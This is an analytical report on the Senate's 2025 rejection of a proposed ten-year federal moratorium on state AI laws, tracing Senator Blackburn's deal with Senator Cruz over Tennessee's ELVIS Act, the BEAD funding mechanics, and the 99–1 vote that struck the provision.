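# Senator Marsha Blackburn and the collapse of the 2025 federal AI moratorium

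## How a ten-year ban on state AI laws entered the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The Senate rewrote this ban, known as the moratorium, during June and voted 99–1 on 1 July to delete it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the Senate's version and championed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had sponsored legislation on children's online safety, opposed it, partly because it threatened a Tennessee law that protects performers' voices from imitation. She then made a deal with Cruz, withdrew from it, and offered the amendment that removed the moratorium.

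Cruz did not invent the moratorium. It came to him from the House, and the idea had been in circulation since the year before.

### The idea and the House text

Congress can override state law by passing a federal one, a power called preemption. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed recent cases and found that Congress rarely displaces state rules without writing federal ones to replace them. The moratorium came with no replacement rules. Its advocates did have a loose precedent in a 1998 law that barred taxes on internet access for three years and that Congress later made permanent. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) held up that law as a model for AI, arguing that Congress could claim authority over interstate commerce and then leave it unregulated.

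The best-known advocate was Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He first proposed a moratorium in a 2024 post on the institute's website, according to the institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. He put the proposal to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer 2025). The committee included a ban in its part of the budget bill the next month. It is hard to establish how much the drafters took from Thierer, but he testified for the idea before a House subcommittee in the week the House passed the bill.

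The ban was section 43201 of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, a Consumer Choice Center article in favour of the ban, quotes the section. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. States could still have passed AI laws, but the ban on enforcement covered both new and existing ones.

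The ban's scope depended heavily on the phrase "automated decision systems". Cruz's later draft, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) prints in full, covered any process built on AI, machine learning, "statistical modeling" or "data analytics" whose output, such as a score or a recommendation, materially influences or replaces a human decision. That includes many systems that people wouldn't ordinarily call AI. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that the ban could block state oversight of insurance algorithms and of the models used to set utility rates.

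The House and Senate drafts contained similar exceptions. A state could keep a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. It could charge reasonable, cost-based fees if it treated comparable systems alike. It could also enforce generally applicable laws, which are not aimed at AI but can apply to it, such as a ban on deceptive business practices. Thierer argued in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* that this last exception would leave legislators free to write new technology-neutral rules. Blackburn's objection depended on whether Tennessee's voice law would qualify.

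The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

### Why supporters wanted it

Supporters of the ban started with the number of pending bills. Thierer said more than 1,000 AI-related measures were pending across the country and warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". Most bills never become law. Reason (2025) reported that states considered 635 in 2024 and enacted nearly 100, or about one in six. At that rate, a thousand bills would produce a little over 150 laws, which is still a lot for a small company to follow.

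The second argument for the ban was that it would help small companies. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that conflicting local rules fall hardest on firms without the staff to work through them. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, described compliance on "a paper-thin budget" as a barrier to entering the market. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published both statements in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements.

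The argument was also partly constitutional. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so a large state with strict rules can in practice set the rules for all the others. In testimony to the House, Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital, and asked Congress to protect "interstate algorithmic commerce" from it. The worry was to some degree bipartisan. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including one his own state had passed.

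Cruz's first argument was competition with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, his one-page summary of the provision, warned that the United States could cede its lead to China unless Congress acted quickly. It added that no single state should write the rules for the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also supported the moratorium. Axios counted some of the world's wealthiest companies among its backers, though much of the public lobbying came from associations, including the Meta-backed American Edge Project. NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association also lobbied for the moratorium, according to a Politico report reprinted in Mostly Medicaid's *Senate GOP dealt major blow on megabill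 health care plans*.

The divergence among state laws is a stronger argument for one national standard than for the moratorium, which set no standard. Several supporters responded that the pause would give Congress time to write one. Historically, however, diverging state laws alone have not usually been enough to justify preemption, the Carnegie Endowment found.

### From a ban to a condition on money

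The House text had a procedural problem in the Senate. Most bills there need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority. The Byrd rule bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no effect on the budget, or an effect that is merely incidental to some other purpose. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, which left it open to objection under this rule. If a senator objects to a provision that breaks the rule, keeping it takes 60 votes. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify.

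Cruz responded by attaching the ban to a grant. On 5 June he released a text that amended the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service. The text added $500 million, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred new awards to any state that broke the moratorium. Part of the House ban survived, though Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) treated it as gone. Subsection (p) set a condition on money, but under subsection (q) "no eligible entity" could enforce its AI laws, and the BEAD statute defines an eligible entity as a state or territory. The Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that this bound every state, whether or not it took BEAD money.

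A second draft fixed this by limiting subsection (q) to states that received BEAD obligations after the bill became law. The drafters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million of the new money for negotiating bulk contracts for AI infrastructure. According to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025), people familiar with the review said that the $25 million and Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates giving parts of the section a small budgetary effect helped the provision get through.

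The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, considered the provision more than once within a week, so accounts of "the ruling" do not all refer to the same one. She first cleared it, to some surprise, on Saturday 21 June; MLex's *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025) is time-stamped that evening. Cruz published the revised text on Wednesday 25 June, and he and Cantwell met MacDonough that night. On Thursday Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough wanted a rewrite. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, understood that she had reopened her review, which he called "unusual but wonderful" in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). Cruz's office would not discuss the consultations and accused Democrats of wishful thinking. On Friday 27 June MacDonough again found that the provision complied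 with the Byrd rule, and Cruz said the issue was settled.

What had troubled her, by Cantwell's account and that of an unnamed source, was which pot of money the provision put at stake.

### $500 million or $42 billion

Cruz's committee said a state would face the pause "if – and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million. Cantwell said the text made the entire $42 billion conditional on accepting the pause, and both sides could cite clauses that supported their reading.

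Congress created the BEAD programme in 2021, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, divided the money among 56 states and territories. By the end of 2024, NTIA had "obligated" all of it, meaning it had legally committed each state's share, but it had paid out very little. States still needed NTIA to approve their final plans before they could pass most of the money on to the companies that would lay the cable.

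Cruz's reading depends on when the money was obligated. Subsection (p) restricted what NTIA could obligate "on and after the date of enactment of this subsection". Subsection (q) applied to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated on or after" that date. NTIA had already obligated the old money, so only the new money could trigger either clause. Cruz's office said the CBO had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). But a cost estimate would not bind the Commerce Department or a court.

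Cantwell read the words "this section" as meaning the whole BEAD statute, not just the new appropriation. She also pointed out that (p) covered money obligated for the spending of a state "or any other subgrantee". The states had not yet obligated anything to their subgrantees, the broadband companies, so on her reading the new condition applied to every dollar. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause even if it wanted none of the new money. Weiner (2025), a former chief counsel of NTIA, leaned toward the same reading in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, observing that if the drafters had wanted to condition only the $500 million, they could have simply cross-referenced the clause that appropriated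 it.

A different clause did the most damage to Cruz's position. It let the Commerce Department "deobligate grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" that was "not in compliance with subsection (q) or (r)", where (r) was the rule on bulk contracts. In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed with Cruz that (p) concerned only new money. But the deobligation clause didn't limit the funds by date or source, and they concluded that it "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. A state that took any part of the new fund and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose all its grant money. Texas, for instance, had an allocation of $3.3 billion. If NTIA had divided the new money in the same proportions, Texas would have put that sum at risk in exchange for a little under $40 million.

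A state that took none of the new money faced a less direct risk: Commerce could still withdraw old money on other grounds, such as poor performance, and make the pause a condition of awarding it again. Weiner thought this was a practical possibility, since NTIA had rewritten the terms of existing BEAD awards as recently as 9 June and its decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court. Lutnick, whose department would have run the scheme, weakened Cruz's case by announcing that the bill created "a single national standard for AI", which an optional grant could do only if practically every state signed up.

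Bullock and Arnold also pointed out that subsection (q) was a plain prohibition, and that nothing in it made the loss of funds the only penalty. Courts have let private parties sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore probably have sued to stop a participating state from enforcing its AI law, whatever the Commerce Department chose to do. In that case, the condition would have worked much like the House's ban for participating states.

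Senate Republicans released another draft on 27 June, or on the 28th by some accounts. The Center for American Progress (2025), in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, had attacked the earlier wording clause by clause, and it judged that the new draft resolved nearly all of its complaints about existing BEAD money. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, disagreed, and on 30 June they still thought a court would most likely find all $42.45 billion at risk. By then, Cruz's office was conceding part of the point. It told Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) that a state could lose existing BEAD money only if it had accepted the extra funds. That is a narrower claim than saying only the $500 million was ever at risk, and it meant that any state that took the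 new money would put its existing money at risk.

MacDonough's approval let the provision stay in the bill, but a simple majority could still strike it during the vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before the Senate's final vote on a reconciliation bill. Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025) reported that if every Democrat voted to remove the pause, four Republicans would be enough. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already signed a letter asking the majority leader to take it out, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it. Cruz needed to win back at least one of them. After a committee hearing on 25 June, he called Blackburn over, and the two went into a side room for about twenty minutes.

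## The ELVIS Act and the five-year compromise

Blackburn wanted Cruz to protect Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which had been in force for less than a year. The state's legislature passed it in March 2024, and it took effect that July. Whether the moratorium threatened the Act depends on the provision.

### What the Act added

Tennessee's 1984 likeness law gave people a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, and let them sue anyone who knowingly used one of these without consent to advertise, sell goods or raise funds. It did not cover voices, or uses unrelated to selling or fundraising.

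The ELVIS Act (Tennessee General Assembly, *Public Chapter No. 588*, 2024) added voices to the list. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the sound contains the person's actual voice or a simulation of it. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the Act, and the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *The ELVIS Act* that the law also applies to human singers who imitate other artists.

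Legislators also created two new grounds for a lawsuit. Under the first, a person is liable for publishing, performing, distributing or otherwise making available someone's voice or likeness while knowing that the use is unauthorised, even if it involves no advertisement or sale. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor’s Desk* warned that this seemed broad enough to cover news reports, documentaries and books. The Act exempts news, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects them.

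The second is a rule on tools. It applies to anyone who makes available "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not agreed. The supplier is liable even if somebody else makes the fake recording. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, said this rule takes "direct aim at AI platforms". But its reach is uncertain. A model built and sold to sound like one star clearly falls under it. A service that can copy any voice from a short clip arguably doesn't, because its main purpose isn't to produce a particular person's voice.

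A person whose voice is used without permission can sue, and so can a record company that has an exclusive contract with the artist. The right passes to heirs and lasts for ten years after death, then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially without a two-year gap. A winning plaintiff can recover actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the imitation. Right of Publicity Roadmap (2024), which compares the old and new texts, shows that courts can also issue injunctions and order the destruction of infringing material. Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanor, so a prosecutor can bring a case.

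Nashville's music industry had an obvious interest in the Act. The law firm Benesch connected it to the size of the state's music business, which supports more than 61,000 jobs. Imitations were also getting good enough to fool listeners. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* cites viral songs that were supposedly new work by the rapper Drake. Copyright was little help because it protects a particular song or recording, not the sound of a singer's voice, so a cloned voice singing a new song may copy nothing the singer owns.

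The country singer Martina McBride described the danger of voice cloning to a Senate subcommittee on 21 May 2025. Fans had told her that her song "Independence Day", about domestic violence, gave them the strength to leave abusive homes, and she asked the senators to imagine a clone of her voice singing songs that justified abuse. At the same hearing, according to the U.S. Senate record, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports described a test of six voice-cloning services. Four had no reasonable technical safeguard to check that the speaker had consented, and only required the customer to tick a box.

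### Blackburn's objection and Cruz's denial

Blackburn chaired that hearing the day before the House passed its ban, and she used it to object to overriding laws like the ELVIS Act. Tech Policy Press reported her saying that until Congress had passed a preemptive law of its own, "we can’t call for a moratorium on those things". She objected to a moratorium that came before a federal law, which left room for preemption later.

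She was more specific on 18 June, at an online press conference with Cantwell and the attorneys general of their two states. She said a moratorium "would prohibit our state from implementing that work", meaning the ELVIS Act. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, was more careful. According to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), he accepted that Tennessee "would have an argument under the exception" when it applied its traditional laws to AI. He worried that technology companies would dispute that argument, and that AI products would outgrow the older laws.

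Blackburn, Hawley and Paul then sent a joint letter to the majority leader, John Thune, on Wednesday 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025). That week she also privately offered Cruz a two-year moratorium that exempted existing state AI laws, civil torts and laws on children's online safety, according to Axios (2025).

Cruz's public answer came on 26 June: "The text as written does not impact in any way the Elvis Act". Votes depended on whether he was right. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said that if so, she would probably stay with him, and Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was waiting to see whether he and Blackburn could settle the matter. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* has all three remarks. (The ELVIS Act is not a copyright law, although Graham also talked about it as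 one.)

The text Cruz was defending let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, and his claim holds up fairly well for the rule on voice use, which does not single out any technology. Someone who hires an impersonator is liable on the same terms as someone who uses an AI model, if both know the singer has not agreed. The rule arguably regulates only what people publish, not AI systems, in which case it would not have needed an exemption.

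The rule on tools is harder for him. Its wording is also neutral, and in theory it could apply to a machine with no AI in it. But it makes a supplier liable for what its software is built to do, and nearly all software that can produce a particular person's voice is AI. The moratorium specifically listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not place on AI systems. A court would have had to decide whether neutral wording makes a law generally applicable when its main targets are AI companies, and Tennessee could not have been sure of winning.

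So Cruz's "in any way" was too strong, but Blackburn also overstated her case on 18 June, because much of the Act would probably have stayed enforceable under the original exemption.

### The five-year text

On Friday 27 June, Blackburn's office said that she had made "repeated attempts" to find a solution with Cruz and would offer an amendment to remove the provision, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Two days later she and Cruz had a deal. The Congressional Record (2025) prints it as amendment 2602, which replaced all of section 40012 but kept most of the earlier mechanisms.

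The amendment cut the pause from ten years to five, counting from the day the budget bill became law, and still applied it only to states that took some of the new $500 million. Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025, so the pause would have ended in July 2030 for every participating state, no matter when it took the money.

The earlier exceptions also remained. For example, a state could still enforce a law that placed no substantive requirement on AI systems, or one whose requirements came from federal law or a generally applicable law. The concessions to Blackburn were in the exemption for generally applicable laws. The amendment's examples were laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their identity), and "protection of a person’s name, image, voice, or likeness". Documentation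 necessary for enforcing these laws was also exempt.

Under the burden clause, the exemption covered such laws, "or a body of common law, that may address, without undue or disproportionate burden," AI systems "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation". Judges make common law through their decisions. The amendment did not define "generally applicable", "undue" or "disproportionate".

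Blackburn explained why she had accepted the compromise in a statement on Sunday 29 June, quoted by Axios. She said she wanted to avoid undoing "the progress states like Tennessee have made" and was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She also looked forward to working with him on the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, and urged Congress to get the budget bill to the president. News From The States reported that the new version would spare the ELVIS Act.

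The compromise gave Blackburn less than she had asked for earlier that week. It set the moratorium at five years instead of two, but the change to the exemption matters more for the ELVIS Act. Her proposal would have exempted existing state AI laws outright, so Tennessee would have had to show only that its law was already on the books. The compromise named the law's subject in its exemption but added a test the law would also have to meet.

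### What the burden clause applied to

Bullock and Arnold published an analysis of the new text at 9:55 on Sunday night, arguing that it probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn had in mind. They noted that a comma separates the burden clause from the list before it, which suggests that the clause qualifies everything on the list and not only "a body of common law". They also argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, so a test that applied to it alone would have had little effect. A statute like the ELVIS Act could easily fail the test because, in their view, its effects fall almost entirely on AI companies.

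Other critics reached the same conclusion. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to Senate leaders that laws passed in response to AI "burden AI systems by design". Cantwell thought the problem went well beyond recent laws. Her examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* included a 1981 Arkansas restriction on automated telemarketing calls. Both said that the side relying on a state law would have to prove that the law imposed no undue burden, but the amendment itself did not settle who had the burden of proof.

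The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the compromise. It argued that the new language "clarifies what was already true," because generally applicable laws were already exempt and the amendment just named a few of them. It disagreed with the critics' reading of the burden clause ("I do not read it that way") and predicted the opposite problem, that states would stretch the exemption to pass AI rules under another name.

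That prediction may well have been right, but it does not explain the purpose of the burden clause. The earlier text had exempted generally applicable laws without any such test, as Bullock and Arnold noted, so the amendment did more than clarify. The grammar also supports their reading. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court treated a comma before a trailing phrase as evidence that the phrase applied to everything before it. The burden clause also ends by referring to the purposes of "the law or regulation", the words that open the exemption, and those words fit a statute much better than a body of judge-made law.

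It is less clear that the ELVIS Act would have failed the test, because the result depends on what a court compares the burden on AI with. If the comparison were with the burden on other technologies, the rule on tools would almost certainly fail, since few other technologies can do what it forbids. A court might instead compare the burden with the law's purpose, and the phrase "reasonably effectuate" gives this reading some support. The act would then have a better chance, since a law against copying voices has to burden people who sell voice-copying tools. Tennessee could also have argued that Congress would not list laws protecting a person's voice and then take the protection away. However, the list would still have had a use without the ELVIS Act, because many states have older publicity laws that were not written for AI.

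On balance, the wording supports Bullock and Arnold about the rule on tools. Their case is weaker for the rule on voice use, which also covers human imitators and applies however the recording was made. They treated the whole Act as "almost exclusively" targeting AI, but that description fits only the rule on tools. For that rule, the deal may have left Tennessee slightly worse off than the text Blackburn had objected to, because the state would have had to pass a burden test as well as show that its law was generally applicable.

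### A lawsuit in Tennessee

Suppose the amendment had become law and Tennessee had taken a share of the $500 million. Without a named Nashville singer's consent, a firm sells an AI model that imitates the singer and posts a few sample songs on its website. The singer sues in a Tennessee court, citing the rule on tools against the model and the rule on voice use against the samples.

The firm would reply that Tennessee had promised not to enforce such laws until July 2030. The singer would first answer that the pause bound states and their subdivisions, and that Tennessee isn't enforcing anything in a private lawsuit. That is reasonable, but the reference to "civil liability" suggests that the drafters meant to cover private claims, and Cantwell assumed that they had. A prosecutor who charged the firm with the misdemeanor couldn't make this argument, because a prosecution is plainly enforcement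 by the state.

If the pause did cover the lawsuit, the court would turn to the burden clause. The claim over the sample songs would probably go ahead, because the firm would be liable for them even if it had hired a human impersonator. The claim over the model would probably fail, at least until the pause ended. If Bullock and Arnold were right that companies could enforce the pause themselves, the firm could ask a court to rule, before the singer sued, that Tennessee could not apply the rule on tools.

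Tennessee's proportional share of the new fund would have been around $9 million, but breaking the pause could have put its existing BEAD allocation of about $813 million at risk. A state attorney general might therefore reasonably have left doubtful cases alone.

One lawsuit shows why the difference between the two rules matters. On 6 November 2026 the estate of Elvis Presley sued Suno, a company whose AI generates music, in California, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. The estate accuses Suno of violating the ELVIS Act, as So (2026) reported in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*. Suno makes all kinds of music, so it would be hard to show that its primary purpose is to produce Presley's voice. The estate's claim looks easier to make under the rule on voice use. The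 case would also have tested the meaning of "enforce", since a court in California is not part of the state of Tennessee.

If Tennessee had declined the money, the pause would not have applied to it, and the singer could still have used both rules against the firm. Declining was a realistic option. Tennessee's governor was among 17 Republican governors who had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and the coalition expected many states with AI laws to turn the money down. Cantwell doubted that these states would be free to refuse, arguing that Lutnick could make accepting the new money a condition of approving a state's broadband plan.

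The ELVIS Act would therefore have remained law under the compromise, and human imitators would still have been liable. But if Tennessee had taken the money, the Act's rule on tools would probably have been unenforceable against AI companies for up to five years. The House's version would have applied whether or not Tennessee agreed to it.

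## Blackburn's withdrawal and the 99–1 vote

The compromise lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew from it on the evening of Monday 30 June 2025, and at 4:24 on Tuesday morning the Senate voted to delete the moratorium.

On Sunday the deal looked good for both Cruz and Blackburn. Cruz had won over the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic, and Blackburn had her exemptions. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. But on Monday advocacy groups forwarded Bullock and Arnold's critique of the burden clause to Senate leaders.

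### Monday 30 June

Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published by The Verge, a technology site, follows Monday almost hour by hour. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, an advocacy group, phoned Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Davis wanted Bannon to spend the first hour of his daily programme, *War Room*, attacking the deal. Bannon had assumed that Blackburn's agreement settled the matter. Davis told him that the compromise was worse than the original, then went on air and urged viewers to call their senators and reject what he called "AI amnesty" for the big technology companies.

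Senators began voting on amendments at about 9:30 a.m., according to The Washington Times (2025). Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment that day to remove the moratorium. By 2 p.m. a lobbyist with Republican connections had told Nguyen that Blackburn seemed to be preparing one too.

At around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his programme that Blackburn had abandoned the deal, but a Republican aide told reporters that she still supported it. Two hours later Blackburn confirmed Bannon's account in a statement, thanking Cruz for his efforts but calling the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". When Axios asked whether she was negotiating further changes, her spokesperson replied that she now supported removing the provision. At about 9 p.m. she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove it. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican,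 also backed the amendment, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

Cruz did not give up immediately. "The night is young," he told a Punchbowl News reporter, a remark the Washington Examiner also quoted in *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. His allies hoped that Trump would publicly endorse the compromise, which would have made it much easier for Republicans to vote for it. Nguyen heard a rumour that a statement would come at 1 a.m., but Trump never issued one. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who recalled that everyone realised around that time that "the votes weren't there".

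### Who pressed against the deal

Most public officials who opposed the moratorium did so before the compromise existed. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* describes a letter from 40 attorneys general, who called the proposal "irresponsible", and another from more than 260 state legislators representing all 50 states. Blackburn and Nguyen both put the number of attorneys general at 37. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the 17 Republican governors. In their letter, they praised Trump's budget bill and ambitions for AI but refused to support a provision that "takes away states’ powers to protect our citizens".

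The governors' letter was awkward for Cruz because its signatories were Republicans who wanted the rest of the bill to pass. A letter to him from Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, his home state, was also awkward. She told Woolf that Texas had just passed a law to protect children from harms involving AI and that its legislature would not meet again in regular session for two years. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers in the week before the vote. She argued that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

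The moratorium also put the budget bill at risk in the House, which had first passed it by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She said she would vote against it if the Senate returned it with the moratorium intact.

A smaller set of objections, all from Monday, concerned the five-year text itself and came from groups speaking for the children and creators whom Blackburn believed she had protected. Cantwell's staff gathered them in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had released the language late at night without consulting the group. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, shared Bullock and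 Arnold's worry about the ELVIS Act. The Writers Guild of America East asked people to phone their senators at once because it expected a vote as early as that afternoon.

The private lobbying is harder to establish than these public events, because much of what is known comes from the people who did it. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, but those are his own figures. He also told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz to support the moratorium. Trump did stay silent in public, which is consistent with Davis's account but does not confirm it, because Trump also wanted the whole bill on his desk by 4 July and had little to gain from taking sides in a Republican quarrel over one section of it.

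Bannon says he spoke to Blackburn on Monday morning and told her that his audience would support her and that she didn't have to compromise. His broadcast that evening, two hours before her statement, is good evidence that they were in contact but weaker evidence that he persuaded her. Her spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that he had. Republican staffers and technology lobbyists nevertheless gave Bannon and Davis all the credit when they talked to Nguyen. So did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, who said events "basically went down" as the two men described. Transformer gave more weight to Bullock and Arnold's analysis and to the groups that circulated it, and concluded that Blackburn backed out when she learned that the exemptions didn't do what she thought.

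Blackburn has said little that would settle why she withdrew. She gave Politico no explanation beyond her statement. A week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025), an article on her website, cited the governors and attorneys general who had opposed the moratorium but did not mention her deal with Cruz. In her statement on Monday she objected to the language, which fits Transformer's account, but she would probably have done the same if she had given in to pressure from Bannon. The most likely explanation is that the reaction from her own party made the deal hard to keep supporting and the legal analysis gave her a respectable reason to withdraw.

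### The floor speeches

The Blackburn–Cruz compromise was still on the Senate's list early on Tuesday. John Thune, the majority leader, obtained unanimous consent for a series of amendments, beginning with the compromise and then Blackburn's amendment to strike. At 4:04 a.m., just after Thune obtained consent, Cruz called up the compromise and gave a short, angry speech about it. (The Congressional Record dates these events and those that follow to 30 June, because the Senate had not adjourned since Monday morning.)

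"Our deal would have passed easily," Cruz said, but "a couple of hours ago, the other side backed out." Blackburn had announced her withdrawal about eight hours earlier, so he was either speaking imprecisely or had kept negotiating until well after midnight. He reminded his colleagues that in the Senate "your word is your currency". He blamed "outside interests" and did not criticise Blackburn by name. He listed interests including the Chinese government, the California governor Gavin Newsom, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "transgender groups".

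He gave no evidence that any of them had influenced Blackburn, a conservative Republican with little reason to do what Newsom or Weingarten wanted. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. His report that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" is more credible. Trump never said so publicly, but Nguyen also heard that Trump had approved the compromise over the weekend.

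Blackburn's reply was milder. She thanked Cruz for his work and said there were "problems with the language". She regretted that they had not found a compromise to protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and "House Members who have expressed concern". These were mostly the people who had been pressing her party to drop the moratorium. She mentioned artists and children only later in the speech.

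She also made a broader argument that did not depend on the wording of any exemption. She said Congress "cannot legislate on emerging technology", citing its failure to pass an online privacy law or the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on voice and likeness. The states had acted, so Congress should not stop them. She had said much the same in May. This is a good argument against the compromise as well as the original moratorium, so it is hard to explain why she had accepted a five-year version on Sunday. The simplest explanation is that she had thought the exemptions covered the laws she cared about.

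Both senators said the compromise collapsed because people outside the Senate objected to it, but they disagreed about who those people were. Cruz named opponents on the left and in China, while Blackburn named elected officials, many of them Republicans. The documentary record supports Blackburn's list much better than Cruz's.

### How the vote came about

Cruz withdrew the compromise, saying that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote. In a voice vote, senators call out "aye" or "no" together and the presiding officer judges which side has won, with no record of how each senator voted. The Senate had used this method about half an hour earlier for an amendment on unemployment benefits for millionaires.

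Blackburn instead asked for a recorded vote, which one-fifth of the senators present can demand, and she got it. Without her request, the Senate would have recorded only that it had agreed to the amendment, with no 99–1 count.

Her amendment, number 2814, read in full, "Strike section 40012." It therefore removed the $500 million for the states along with the moratorium. According to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's floor log (2025), voting began at 4:09 a.m. and ended 15 minutes later. All 47 Democrats and independents voted yes, as did 52 of the 53 Republicans, including Cruz.

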